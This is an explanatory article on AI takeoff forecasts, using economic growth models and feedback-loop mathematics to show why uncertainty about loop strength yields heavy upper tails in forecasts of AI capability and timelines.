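# Feedback loops and the upper tail of AI takeoff forecasts: can more evidence narrow the range?

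## What does an AI takeoff forecast predict, and what is its upper tail?

An AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from doing much of the work of AI research to far exceeding human ability. A takeoff forecast estimates how fast that period will run. The speed is hard to predict because better AI systems speed up the research that improves AI, and a modest difference in how strongly they do so can make the difference between a transition that takes many years and one that takes months. Forecasters therefore give a range of speeds. The upper tail is the fast end of that range, where developers and governments would have the least time to react.

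The speed of a takeoff is separate from its start date. A takeoff could begin in 2028 and last ten years, or begin in 2045 and finish within one. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, distinguishes the two. He measures speed by the time between AI that could readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and AI that could automate all of them. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper, report his median estimates as about three years for that period and 2043 for the arrival of AI with an impact like that of the industrial revolution.

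A takeoff forecast also depends on its start and end points. In a summary hosted by Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that published his report, Davidson says the later stretch, from human-level AI to superintelligence, is not his focus. Other forecasters mainly study that stretch, so their figures can differ from his without contradicting them.

### The loops

The most discussed feedback loop involves software. AI systems write better training algorithms, prepare better data or find ways to run a model with less compute. The next generation is more capable on the same hardware and does the next round of research. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, estimate that the main delay in this loop, training a new leading model, takes about three months.

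A slower loop runs through chip technology. AI takes over design work at firms such as Nvidia and TSMC, the new chips do more calculations per second, and the extra computing power ("compute") goes into training better AI and running more copies. Factories need many months to adopt the new technology and print enough chips to matter. Davidson and colleagues add a loop in which robots build the chip factories. They expect this loop to start last because a factory takes years to build.

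Another feedback loop is financial. An AI company sells the use of its systems, buys chips with the proceeds, and uses the chips to train better systems and serve more customers. *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, an article from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, gives the example of a chip that costs about two dollars an hour to run. If the chip does the work of a human professional and earns twenty dollars in that hour, its owner will want more chips. Investors can also provide the money, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) notes that outside investment currently finances most of what AI laboratories spend. The paper adds that this loop can operate without new algorithms, since more compute raises capability by itself.

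### From Good to the growth models

The mathematician I. J. Good gave the classic account of this idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better one, and there would "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". Good had already made a forecast of takeoff speed, with no measurements to support it, in a 1959 text quoted by Shah and colleagues. He guessed that no mechanical brain would be really useful until it came close to a critical size, and that the transition from no very good machine to a great many would then be very short.

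Good's "unquestionably" is too strong. As Cunningham and colleagues argue, diminishing returns can stop the explosion, with each machine improving its successor by less than the one before, and so can a bottleneck such as a shortage of compute for experiments. In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, recast Good's claim as a question about the returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much extra thinking results from using thinking to build better thinkers. Economists already had a model for a closely related question, and Davidson's 2023 forecast and most of the later quantitative work build on that model.

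Researchers do not yet agree on terms. Cunningham and colleagues use "intelligence explosion" only for capability that goes to infinity in finite time, while Davidson and colleagues use it for any very fast progress driven by the feedback loops, without setting a threshold. A more useful term is "self-sustaining acceleration", which means growth that speeds up even when people, compute and other outside inputs stay fixed.

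### The research equation

Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, set out to repair a fault in the growth theory of the day. Many models implied that more researchers should mean faster growth, and the record of the industrialised countries did not bear this out. His equation, in the form that AI forecasters use, fits on one line:

growth rate of A = θ × I^λ × A^(−β)

A is the level of technology. For AI software, this is algorithmic efficiency, so doubling A halves the compute needed to reach a given capability. I is research input, and θ is a constant that sets the scale. The exponent λ accounts for duplicated effort. If two teams work on the same discovery, progress less than doubles when the number of researchers doubles, so λ is below 1.

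A positive exponent β counts against Good's argument. The last factor then shrinks as A rises, so a research staff of constant size delivers ever smaller percentage gains. Economists describe this as ideas getting harder to find, and computer chips are the best-known case. *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones, 2021) reports that the number of transistors on a chip grew at a stable 35 per cent a year for about five decades, but by the end each doubling took 18 times the research effort it had in the early 1970s. The paper estimates β at about 0.2 for chips and, with λ set at 1, about 3 for the United States economy as a whole.

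The ratio λ/β is the returns to research, r. If research input grows steadily, r is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. With λ at 1, the two values of β imply an r of about 5 for chips and about one third for the whole economy. Ideas got harder to find in both cases, but at very different rates, so diminishing returns alone don't determine whether a takeoff speeds up or stalls.

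Suppose that AI does all the research and the stock of chips stays fixed. Doubling algorithmic efficiency, A, then lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so research input rises in proportion to A. In the equation, the extra researchers contribute a factor of A^λ and the harder ideas a factor of A^(−β). If λ is larger than β, which is the same as r above 1, each gain in efficiency adds more than enough research to offset the harder ideas, and growth accelerates. If r is below 1, growth continues but slows. Shah and colleagues, who set out this derivation, warn that it overestimates growth by leaving out the compute that experiments need, and underestimates it by holding the stock of chips fixed when that stock will probably grow.

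### Loop strength and its many symbols

Loop strength, L, is the more general quantity. It is the percentage improvement in the next round that results from a one per cent improvement in the current one. If L is 0.5, a one per cent gain leads to a gain of 0.5 per cent, then 0.25 per cent, and the gains shrink towards zero. They grow if L is 1.2, from one per cent to 1.2 per cent and then 1.44 per cent.

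L equals r only when AI does all the research on a fixed stock of compute. For other conditions, Cunningham and colleagues multiply the return to research by how strongly research effort responds to AI capability and by how strongly capability responds to algorithmic efficiency. While people still do most of the work, a slightly better AI adds little to the total research effort, so L can be well below 1 even when r is above 1. A high estimate of r therefore doesn't prove that an acceleration has begun.

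Papers use different symbols for closely related thresholds, and their values are not interchangeable. Shah and colleagues use both r and γ, which equals 1 + λ − β. Cunningham and colleagues use a "total elasticity", which equals γ in the simple fully automated case. These measures all cross 1 at the same point but can otherwise differ. With λ at 1 and β at 0.2, r is 5 and γ is 1.8, and a reader who saw the two figures in separate papers might mistake them for competing estimates. Jones also switches between β and φ, where φ is 1 − β. In the same example φ is only 0.8, because it covers the help that existing knowledge gives to a fixed number of researchers and leaves out the new AI researchers.

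### Three quantities called takeoff speed

Even with the loop agreed, "takeoff speed" can mean the level of capability at a given date, the rate of growth, or the time between two milestones. One published range shows how far these diverge. 80,000 Hours report an estimate of Davidson's from March 2025 that AI would most likely fit three years of progress into one, and possibly ten. They also reckon that better algorithms have multiplied the number of AI models a given set of chips can run by more than three each year, and they start their illustration with 10 million digital workers. Carrying the same arithmetic through to the faster case gives this:

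| Quantity | Three years of progress in one | Ten years of progress in one | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth rate, as a multiple of the ordinary pace | 3 | 10 | 3.3 |
| Digital workers after one year | 270 million | about 590 billion | about 2,200 |
| Time to reach 270 million workers | 12 months | 3.6 months | 3.3 |

The 590 billion figure ignores every limit that progress would meet, so it shouldn't be read as a forecast. In general, though, the level after a fixed time compounds the growth rate, so a threefold disagreement about pace becomes a disagreement of three orders of magnitude about where AI stands at the end of the year. Two forecasters can therefore look close or far apart depending on which row they publish.

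### Wide ranges and heavy tails

An uncertain forecaster spreads probability over many outcomes, and percentiles describe that spread. One tenth of the probability lies above the 90th percentile. Fast takeoffs are at the high percentiles when the forecast is of a growth rate or a level of capability, but at the low percentiles when it is of the time between two milestones, because a shorter time means a faster takeoff.

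A wide range and a heavy tail are different things. Human height, for example, has a thin tail. Among men with an average height of 175 centimetres and a standard deviation of 7, about one in 44 is taller than 189 centimetres and about one in 30,000 is taller than 203, so the number falls nearly 700-fold over 14 centimetres. A single extreme height also has little effect on the average. Adding a man of 272 centimetres, about the tallest on record, to a group of a thousand would raise the group's mean height by roughly a millimetre.

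Wealth, by contrast, has a heavy tail, meaning that the probability of exceeding x falls only as a power of x. Among large fortunes, each doubling of the threshold cuts the number of people above it by roughly the same modest factor, whether the threshold goes from $10 million to $20 million or from $1 billion to $2 billion. Extreme cases can therefore dominate the average. If someone with $100 billion joins a thousand people who own $100,000 each, the average jumps to about $100 million, which is far from what anyone in the group owns. If the probability falls in proportion to 1/x or more slowly, the average is infinite.

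Whether a takeoff forecast has such a tail depends partly on which quantity it describes. Suppose a forecaster knows only that AI capability, on some agreed scale, will take between zero and twelve months to double, with every value equally likely. Restated as doublings per year, the same forecast gives a one in ten chance of more than 10 doublings, a one in a hundred chance of more than 100, and an infinite average. The extreme rates all come from doubling times close to zero. If some physical or practical delay keeps the doubling time above one month, the tail stops at 12 doublings a year.

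Knowing that floor would constrain the fast end more than any amount of data on typical doubling times, so it is not obvious how much better measurement would help. Suppose a study narrowed the estimate of r from between 0.5 and 1.5 to between 1.1 and 1.4. The top of the range would barely move, and every value left in it would imply self-sustaining acceleration, where before about half did. It is therefore an open question whether measuring the loop better would shrink the fast end of takeoff forecasts or only make forecasters more certain about the middle.

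## How does feedback turn moderate uncertainty into a heavy upper tail?

The benefit of better measurement at the fast end depends mostly on how far the loop strength, L, is from 1. When L is near 1, a small error in L produces a very large error in the outcome. The simplest case is L below 1, where each round of improvement is smaller than the last and simple algebra gives the total.

### Adding up the rounds

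After a first improvement in algorithmic efficiency, every later round is L times the size of the one before. For any L below 1, the total as a multiple of the first improvement is

S = 1 + L + L² + L³ + …

Everything after the first term is L times the whole series, so S = 1 + L × S. Solving for S gives the gain:

gain = 1 / (1 − L)

When L is 0.5, the gain is 2, so an initial improvement of one per cent grows to two per cent. The rounds never stop, but they shrink fast enough for their sum to stay finite.

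As L rises, the gain grows slowly at first and then very steeply. It is 2 when L is 0.5, 3.3 at 0.7, 10 at 0.9 and 20 at 0.95. A researcher who knows L to within 0.05 can therefore place the gain between 1.8 and 2.2 if the central estimate is 0.5, but only between 6.7 and 20 if it is 0.9. *Why Is Climate Sensitivity So Unpredictable?* (Roe and Baker, 2007) applies the same formula to global warming and gives the rule of thumb that the error in the gain is about the error in L times the square of the gain. This works for small errors but doesn't capture how lopsided the effect of larger ones is. Lowering L from 0.9 to 0.85 reduces the gain by 3.3, while raising it to 0.95 adds 10.

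When several loops act on the same quantity, their combined gain comes from adding their strengths, not their gains. A loop of strength 0.45 has a gain of 1.8 on its own, but two such loops together have a strength of 0.9 and a gain of 10. A forecaster who studied each loop separately and found both harmless could therefore badly underestimate their combined effect. The errors in the estimated strengths also combine, and Roe and Baker point out that an uncertain weak loop can contribute as much to the spread as an uncertain strong one.

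### Why the tail falls only as 1/x

Let p be the probability density that a forecaster puts at L = 1, meaning the probability per unit of L just at that point. If p is above zero, the gain has a heavy tail, and the proof takes two lines:

1. The gain exceeds x when L lies between 1 − 1/x and 1. That strip has a width of 1/x, so for large x the chance of a gain above x is about p/x.
2. The mean gain is the integral of that chance over all x. The integral of p/x is p times the logarithm of x, which grows without limit, so the mean is infinite.

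The gain can have a heavy upper tail even when L itself isn't extreme. If a forecaster were certain that L lies between 0.3 and 1, with every value equally likely, the gain would still have an infinite mean. L doesn't need to follow a normal curve either. RealClimate (2007), a climate-science blog, argued that the tail in warming forecasts stays unless the uncertainty in the feedback has a shape very unlike a normal curve.

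Showing that L stays below some limit short of 1 would remove the tail. If a bottleneck guarantees that L never exceeds 0.9, for example, the gain cannot exceed 10. It would also help to show that the density of L shrinks to zero in proportion to the distance from 1, because the chance of a gain above x would then fall as 1/x² and the mean would be finite. Measuring L with normally distributed errors does neither, because a normal density is above zero everywhere, including at L = 1.

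### What narrowing the estimate does

How much this matters depends on p. Roe and Baker illustrate the climate case with a normal curve with a mean of 0.65 and a standard deviation of 0.13. The table below varies the standard deviation and uses the same mean in every row but the last, where the mean is closer to 1.

| Mean of L | Standard deviation | Standard deviations from mean to 1 | Chance of a gain above 10 (L from 0.9 to 1) | Chance of a gain above 100 (L from 0.99 to 1) | Chance that L is 1 or more |
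|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0.30 | 1.2 | 8.1% | 0.69% | 12% |
| 0.65 | 0.20 | 1.8 | 6.6% | 0.45% | 4.0% |
| 0.65 | 0.13 | 2.7 | 2.4% | 0.09% | 0.4% |
| 0.65 | 0.065 | 5.4 | 0.006% | 0.000005% | 0.000004% |
| 0.80 | 0.13 | 1.5 | 16% | 1.0% | 6.2% |

The gain formula fails in the last column. At L = 1.2 it gives −5, which is meaningless as a total. Each round is larger than the one before, and the gain is then undefined, as Roe and Baker note in their supplement. The columns for gains above 10 and above 100 therefore exclude the last column's probability.

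Narrowing a vague estimate of the feedback reduces the chance of a very large gain surprisingly little. Cutting the standard deviation from 0.30 to 0.20 removes two thirds of the probability of feedback above 1, but lowers the chance of a gain above 10 only from 8.1 to 6.6 per cent. By contrast, halving the standard deviation from 0.13 to 0.065 lowers the chance of a gain above 10 about 400-fold. Narrowing a normal curve pulls probability towards the mean, and some of the probability that was above 1 lands just below it. With a mean of 0.65, the density at 1 is highest when the standard deviation is 0.35, so improving an estimate vaguer than that at first makes the tail just below 1 heavier.

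The number of standard deviations between the mean and 1 is a rough guide to the likelihood of extreme gains. They are a serious possibility at one or two standard deviations and negligible for practical purposes at five. The guide is only rough because the height of the curve also matters. The last row of the table has a taller curve than the first, which gives it a heavier tail even though its mean is slightly more standard deviations from 1. But distance matters most, because the normal curve falls exponentially with the square of the distance.

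The rule also explains why more precise data can make the upper tail heavier. Suppose a forecaster starts with a mean of 0.65 and a standard deviation of 0.13, and a study then halves the standard deviation but moves the mean to 0.85. The mean now lies 2.3 standard deviations from 1 instead of 2.7, and the chance of a gain above 10 rises from 2.4 to 21 per cent.

A simulation in *This Climate Goes to Eleven* (2007), a post on the blog Three-Toed Sloth, drew 10,000 random values of L from a normal curve with a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.1. The top quarter of the resulting gains ran from 3.0 to almost 26. With the standard deviation halved, it ran from 2.7 to 5, so the largest gain fell by four fifths while the start of the top quarter barely moved. The largest gain is partly luck, though. The gain of almost 26 came from an L of about 0.96, and a single draw of 0.99 would have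 produced a gain of 100.

Evidence of this kind changes p, the weight of the tail, but not the exponent. Whatever the standard deviation, the chance of exceeding a given gain eventually falls tenfold for each tenfold increase in the gain, but the standard deviation strongly affects where this pattern begins. With a standard deviation of 0.30, the chance falls about 12-fold between gains of 10 and 100, so the power law nearly holds in that range. With 0.065, it falls more than 1,000-fold over the same range, and the tenfold pattern appears only at gains in the thousands, where almost no probability is left.

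If something caps the gain, its mean is no longer infinite and grows only with the logarithm of the cap. In the row with a mean of 0.65 and a standard deviation of 0.13, p is about 0.08, and raising the cap from 100 to 1,000 adds about 0.2 to the mean gain. In the last row, p is about 0.9, and the same change adds more than 2. So a forecast with an infinite mean can be one in which extreme cases hardly affect the capped mean, or one in which the capped mean depends mainly on the choice of cap.

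### From one improvement to a rate of growth

Laboratories hire people and buy chips every year, so AI research receives continual outside investment rather than a single improvement followed by rounds of feedback. The same formula applies to the resulting growth rate, which is what a forecaster wants to know.

In the research equation, a one per cent rise in research input raises the growth rate of efficiency by λ per cent, and a one per cent rise in efficiency lowers it by β per cent. Writing g for that growth rate,

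proportional rate of change of g = λ × (growth rate of research input) − β × g

Cunningham and colleagues derive a more general version of this identity and use it to estimate the returns to research from past growth rates. If g is steady, the left side is zero and, since r = λ/β, g equals r times the growth rate of research input.

Now let the AI contribute. Part of the growth in research input comes from outside the loop, through hiring and chip purchases that would happen anyway. Call that part n. The rest comes from better AI and equals s × g, where s is the percentage rise in research effort that follows a one per cent rise in efficiency. The loop strength L is then r × s. Putting this into the steady-growth condition gives

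g = r × (n + s × g) = r n + L × g

and therefore

g = r n / (1 − L)

Without the loop, growth would be r n, so feedback multiplies the growth rate by the gain. If L has any density at 1, long-run growth therefore has the same 1/x tail as the gain, and its mean is infinite.

The consequences are more extreme for growth, because growth compounds. Cunningham and colleagues take research staff and experimental compute at AI laboratories to have roughly tripled each year. If inputs from outside the loop grow at that pace and r is 1, efficiency would triple each year without feedback. It would eventually rise ninefold a year with L at 0.5, about 39-fold with L at 0.7, and about 59,000-fold with L at 0.9. The last figure is not believable as a forecast, because some assumption behind the formula would fail before growth became that fast.

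One such assumption is that r and s stay constant. Cunningham and colleagues call steady growth a reasonable benchmark for the past but do not expect it to continue if self-improvement changes the pace. They also think research effort is becoming more responsive to AI capability, which would raise both s and L.

The formula also depends on n, the growth rate of outside inputs such as staff and chips. A loop below 1 can greatly amplify that growth, but if the inputs stop growing, growth eventually fades to zero, however large the gain.

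### Why a finite horizon softens the tail

All these totals include infinitely many rounds, but only a few rounds fit into a forecast for the next few years. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) calls the time one round takes the generation time. He compares the loop to a microphone 30 metres from its loudspeaker, where the volume climbs in steps of about a tenth of a second because the sound takes that long to reach the microphone. In AI research, a step can last months or years.

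If a round takes three months, roughly the training delay that Davidson and colleagues estimate, two years contain eight rounds and the sum stops at L⁸. A loop with L at 0.5 has almost reached its full gain of 2 by then. With L at 0.9, the gain so far is 6.1 instead of 10, and with L at 0.95 it is 7.4 instead of 20. Even with L at 1, it is only 9. The delay therefore reduces the gain most for the strongest loops, which make up the tail.

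Growth takes time to build up even if each round is instantaneous. Suppose efficiency is growing at r n when a loop of strength L switches on. The identity for g then gives the growth rate after t years, as a multiple of its starting value:

growth multiple = 1 / (1 − L × (1 − e^(−λnt)))

This is the gain formula with L phased in. The factor in the inner brackets starts at zero and climbs towards 1. With λ at 1 and outside inputs tripling each year, the multiples are:

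| L | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 5 years | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 1.9 | 2.6 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.9 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 9.6 | 10 |
| 0.95 | 2.7 | 6.4 | 19 | 20 |
| 1 | 3.0 | 9.0 | 243 | no limit |

After one year, loops that differ enormously in the long run are hard to tell apart, because growth differs by only a factor of two between L at 0.5 and L at 1. The level of efficiency diverges sooner than growth does. With r at 1, efficiency after two years would be 9 times its starting value with no loop, 25 times with L at 0.5, about 360 times with L at 0.9 and about 3,000 times with L at 1.

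A shorter horizon raises the value of L at which the multiple becomes infinite, to 1.5 for one year, 1.125 for two years and 1.004 for five. This nearly removes the upper tail over one or two years but has little effect over five. If L again follows a normal curve with a mean of 0.65 and a standard deviation of 0.13, the chance that growth exceeds ten times its starting rate is about four in 100 million after one year, 0.27 per cent after two years and 2.5 per cent after five, compared with 2.7 per cent in the long run. These figures include the probability that L is above 1.

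These timings depend heavily on n. If outside inputs grew by 10 per cent a year instead of tripling, growth would take more than eleven times as long to come as close to its long-run rate. A lower λ would also slow it. Tripling for five years means 243 times the original inputs, which is hard to imagine for research staff. The long-run rate is therefore best read as the rate towards which a loop moves growth, and many forecasts will end well before AI could reach it.

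A finite horizon offers less protection if L is likely to exceed 1, as it may be for fully automated research. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, cite an estimate of r with a 90 per cent range from 0.727 to 2.094. They fit a log-normal curve to it as an illustration, not a forecast. On that curve, about 9 per cent of the probability lies between 0.9 and 1, where the gain exceeds 10, and 74 per cent lies above 1, where the gain formula doesn't apply. Li and colleagues also prove a counterpart of the 1/x law for the region above 1. Growth takes extremely long to run away when L is only just above 1, so if L may be that close, the waiting time has a heavy tail and an infinite mean.

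## What happens to the forecast if the loop can sustain itself?

When L is above 1, the rounds of improvement have no finite total, so a forecaster has to follow growth through time. The research equation still applies. Hold outside inputs fixed and let research effort rise by s per cent for each one per cent rise in efficiency, as before. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A raised to a power p, where

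p = λ × s − β = β × (L − 1)

So p is positive when L is above 1 and negative when L is below 1. At exactly 1, p is zero and growth is exponential.

In practice p could start below zero and become positive later, because s rises as AI takes over more research tasks. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes this shift. Constant p is still the best case to start with, because it has an exact solution.

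### Growth that reaches infinity on a definite date

Let A₀ be the starting efficiency and g the growth rate at the start, so that

growth rate of A = g × (A/A₀)^p

The easiest way to solve this is to follow the quantity (A/A₀)^(−p), which changes at the constant rate −p × g. After t years it equals 1 − p g t, and therefore

A(t) = A₀ × (1 − p g t)^(−1/p)

If p is positive, the bracket shrinks to zero and A becomes infinite at time 1/(p g). Mathematicians call this finite-time blow-up, or a singularity.

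The blow-up can be pictured as a series of doublings. Suppose g is 1.1 a year, so that efficiency initially triples each year, the pace Cunningham and colleagues use for recent algorithmic progress. With p at 0.5, the first doubling takes 6.4 months and each later one takes 71 per cent as long as the one before. The times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings fit into 1.8 years.

Predicting when the blow-up comes requires a good estimate of β as well as L, because p depends on both. With L at 1.5 and the same g, the blow-up comes after 9.1 years if β is 0.2 and after 1.8 years if β is 1. Doubling the starting pace, g, halves these times.

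Growth can keep accelerating without A becoming infinite at a finite date. Ord considers a growth rate that rises with the logarithm of A instead of a power of it. Successive doublings then take roughly 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of a unit of time, and so on. These times shrink toward zero, but their sum grows without limit, so A stays finite at every date. Ord thinks this could occur if each AI researcher became slightly more productive as the number of researchers rose, though he adds that duplicated effort or harder ideas could easily prevent it.

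### A forecast with some of its probability at infinity

Suppose a forecaster thinks p is equally likely to take any value between −0.5 and 0.5, and wants to forecast the gain in efficiency over two years. With g at 1.1, the median gain is ninefold. The 90th percentile is about 200-fold, the 95th is about 28,000-fold, and the 96th is infinite. Efficiency becomes infinite within two years if p is above 0.45, which has a probability of 4.5 per cent. For a five-year forecast, the probability of an infinite gain is 32 per cent.

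Since efficiency can't be infinite, the model must be wrong somewhere before efficiency becomes infinite. Ord isn't sure anyone in the field disagrees, and Li and colleagues report the same reading of the growth law they study, in which the infinity marks where the model breaks down. Ord compares this to physics, where a singularity in a model is a useful sign that some process missing from the equations must take over. But if efficiency levels off many orders of magnitude above its starting point, the model could still describe most of the gain, even if it holds for only a short time.

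Better data on p helps only up to a certain horizon. If a study narrowed the range to between −0.2 and 0.2, the two-year forecast would no longer include infinity, but 4.5 per cent of the probability would still be at infinity in the five-year forecast, and 27 per cent in the ten-year one. If an estimate leaves any probability on positive values of p, the forecast will include infinity at a long enough horizon.

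The top of the capability forecast therefore depends on whatever stops the growth, much more than it did for L below 1, where the mean gain rose only with the logarithm of the cap. In the two-year forecast with the wider range, capping the gain at a millionfold makes the mean gain about 50,000-fold. Each tenfold increase in the cap then raises the mean about tenfold, while the median stays at ninefold.

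### The long tail changes sides

A forecast of the time to a milestone looks very different, even though it uses the same equation and the same uncertainty about p. The time to a millionfold gain is finite for every value of p:

| p | Time to a millionfold gain | Gain after two years | Gain after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | about 1,800 years | 4.4-fold | 14-fold |
| −0.1 | 27 years | 7.3-fold | 80-fold |
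| 0 | 12.6 years | 9-fold | about 245-fold |
| 0.1 | 6.8 years | 12-fold | about 2,900-fold |
| 0.5 | 1.8 years | infinite | infinite |

If every p between −0.5 and 0.5 is again equally likely, the median time is 12.6 years, the 5th percentile is 2.0 years and the 95th is about 1,000 years. The 5th percentile is about a sixth of the median, while the 95th is about 80 times the median. The long tail is therefore on the slow side in forecasts of time, rather than on the fast side as in forecasts of capability.

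The fast end of a time forecast also changes little with p. Raising p from 0.5 to 1 shortens the wait for a millionfold gain by only 0.9 years, from 1.8 to 0.9. A forecaster who publishes times can therefore look fairly sure about the fast end while having almost no idea how capable AI would be on a given date. Either way of presenting the forecast is reasonable, but readers need the times to judge how much warning there would be and the capability levels to judge what would exist afterwards.

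Uncertainty about the height of a ceiling can likewise dominate a forecast of capability while barely affecting a forecast of dates. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, the research organisation Forethought puts the effective limits of software 6 to 16 orders of magnitude above its efficiency when AI takes over the research. With p at 0.5, the formula gives about 16 hours for software to cover the ten orders of magnitude between the low and high estimates. That is absurd as a prediction, but it shows how little the choice of limit can change the date.

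Some measures of capability could reach infinity without anything impossible happening. Ord's example is the mean time between failures, which becomes infinite if a system's success rate on some kind of task rises to 100 per cent. He notes that the time horizon published by METR, an AI evaluation organisation, behaves similarly. It tracks the length of task an AI system can complete, so an infinite horizon would mean perfect reliability on tasks like those in the test. The system could still lack creativity or need far more examples than a person does to learn something new.

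### Delays

The formula leaves out the time each round takes. Ord shows that if this feedback delay can't fall below some minimum, A is finite at every date, because only finitely many rounds fit into a finite time and each adds a finite amount, however large.

He illustrates the role of the delay with a toy model that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. In the model, AI researchers run on computers and work to make computers faster. Each doubling in computer speed makes the researchers twice as fast, which halves the time to the next doubling. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year and the third takes six months, and speed becomes infinite after four years.

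Suppose, however, that no doubling can take less than a month. The model then follows Solomonoff's path for five doublings and doubles once a month after that. Speed is 64 times its starting value after four years and about 260,000 times after five. If the minimum is a week instead, speed after five years is about a billion billion times its starting value. A minimum doubling time keeps speed finite, but the upper end of the forecast is extremely sensitive to the minimum chosen.

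Ord finds it plausible that a takeoff would begin at a human pace, accelerate as AI shortened the rounds of improvement, and then continue at a much faster but steady exponential rate until it approached a ceiling. Rounds vary widely in length. An AI agent can take seconds to rewrite the software that manages its work, while a new generation of chipmaking equipment can take decades. Ord expects the gains from such software rewrites to run out quickly if the underlying model stays the same.

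In a rough research note, *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Forethought concluded that retraining would slow an acceleration without stopping it. The note's theoretical analysis assumes that training runs gradually get shorter as software improves. In its spreadsheet model, initial training runs of 100 days make the explosion take about three times as long, and runs of 30 days about twice as long. Except with very extreme parameter values, the explosion lasts more than ten months in the 100-day case and more than seven in the 30-day case. This is consistent with Ord's result, since growth can keep accelerating for a long time without reaching infinity.

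### Burtsev's reproduction number

Unlike delays, ceilings weaken the loop itself. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, puts both into one model. He measures capability on a logarithmic scale, x. When an unexpected improvement puts a laboratory slightly ahead of where it would otherwise have been, he asks whether that lead grows or fades over later rounds of development.

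The answer depends on three quantities:

- The recursive gain, a, is how strongly better AI raises the productivity of later research if nothing gets in the way. It is an input to the loop and not the same as the gain 1/(1 − L).
- The operational closure, χ, is the share of that benefit that survives testing, training and deployment. It can be high even when people remain involved, provided that they evaluate and use the AI's work efficiently.
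- The hardening of the research frontier, σ, is how quickly further improvements become harder to find.

Burtsev combines them into a reproduction number:

R = χ × a / σ

The lead grows if R is above 1 and fades if R is below 1. With constant coefficients and no delay, R equals the loop strength L, and σ corresponds to β.

In the basic model, extra money or staff speeds up the returns from the loop and the hardening of the frontier by the same factor, so R doesn't change. Fast progress can therefore come from a weak loop with a large budget, and a loop that has only just become self-sustaining may not look unusual. For example, if capability x rises by 1.1 a year, σ is 0.5, the delay is six months and R is 1.2, Burtsev's equation gives a lead that takes about eight years to double.

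A larger research effort would shorten those eight years, but only to a certain point. If τ is the feedback delay, the lead can never grow faster than

maximum amplification rate = ln R / τ

The lead therefore multiplies by at most R in each delay. With R at 2 and a delay of six months, the maximum growth rate is ln 2 / 0.5, or about 1.4 a year, so the lead takes at least six months to double. Cutting the delay to three months would reduce that minimum to three months, and so would raising R from 2 to 4. Because the maximum rate grows only with the logarithm of R, once R is large, shortening the delay raises the rate more than strengthening the loop by the same factor.

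A fixed delay still permits growth much faster than exponential, as it does in Ord's analysis. This is because x is a logarithm, so doubling a lead in x squares the underlying ratio. At the maximum rate with R at 2, a ten per cent advantage in efficiency would become 21 per cent after six months, 46 per cent after a year and 4.6-fold after two years.

### How a ceiling turns the loop off

To model the ceiling, Burtsev sets present capability at x = 0 and the limit of the current research paradigm at x = 1. He sets hardening to 2/(1 − x), so it is 2 at the start, 4 at the halfway point and infinite at the limit. Closure starts at one half and rises towards 1 as AI gets better at research.

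R increases as closure rises and decreases as hardening rises. With a recursive gain of 3, R starts at 0.75. It peaks at 1.06 around x = 0.2, where closure has risen to 0.88 and hardening is only 2.5. By the halfway point, closure is almost complete, but hardening has doubled from its starting value and R is down to 0.74. The loop therefore sustains itself only between about x = 0.11 and x = 0.30. A higher recursive gain widens this window, but R always falls below 1 close enough to the limit, as long as the realized gain χ × a stays finite.

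Burtsev places artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning broad competence across a chosen set of tasks, at x = 0.5, and artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning substantially better performance on the same tasks, at x = 0.8. He sets the delay at six months and chooses a baseline pace at which AGI would arrive in 2050 without feedback, roughly in line with expert surveys. The times below are his results, and the reproduction numbers are calculated from his formula.

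| Scenario | Recursive gain | R at the start | Highest R | Years to AGI | Years to ASI | Years from AGI to ASI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 0 | 0 | 0 | 24.00 | 96.00 | 72.00 |
| Smooth scaling | 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 21.35 | 74.13 | 52.79 |
| Weakly self-sustaining | 3 | 0.75 | 1.06 | 12.90 | 24.73 | 11.83 |
| Transient takeoff | 6 | 1.5 | 2.1 | 8.40 | 11.08 | 2.69 |
| Rapid transition | 15 | 3.75 | 5.3 | 4.50 | 4.95 | 0.45 |

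Between the first row and the last, the wait for AGI shrinks by a factor of about five, but the interval from AGI to ASI shrinks by a factor of 160, because feedback has longer to compound before the later milestone. Two forecasters could therefore agree on the date of AGI to within a few years and still disagree widely about how soon ASI follows. Feedback also matters below the threshold of 1, where a loop cannot sustain itself. The smooth-scaling loop never comes close to that threshold, yet it brings ASI forward by 22 years.

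These are scenarios, not estimates. Burtsev calls them conditional demonstrations and says that no direct measurements constrain the recursive gain, the rise in closure or the shape of the hardening. The 72 years in the first row depend heavily on his placing ASI at x = 0.8. The same formula gives 32 years at 0.7 and 192 at 0.9. The two fastest scenarios start with R above 1, so they assume the loop was already self-sustaining in 2026.

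The last row shows that a known feedback delay of six months wouldn't guarantee six months between AGI and ASI. In this scenario the transition takes 0.45 years, less than the half-year delay, so ASI arrives before any improvement made by AGI can speed up research. Work already done by the systems just before AGI drives the transition.

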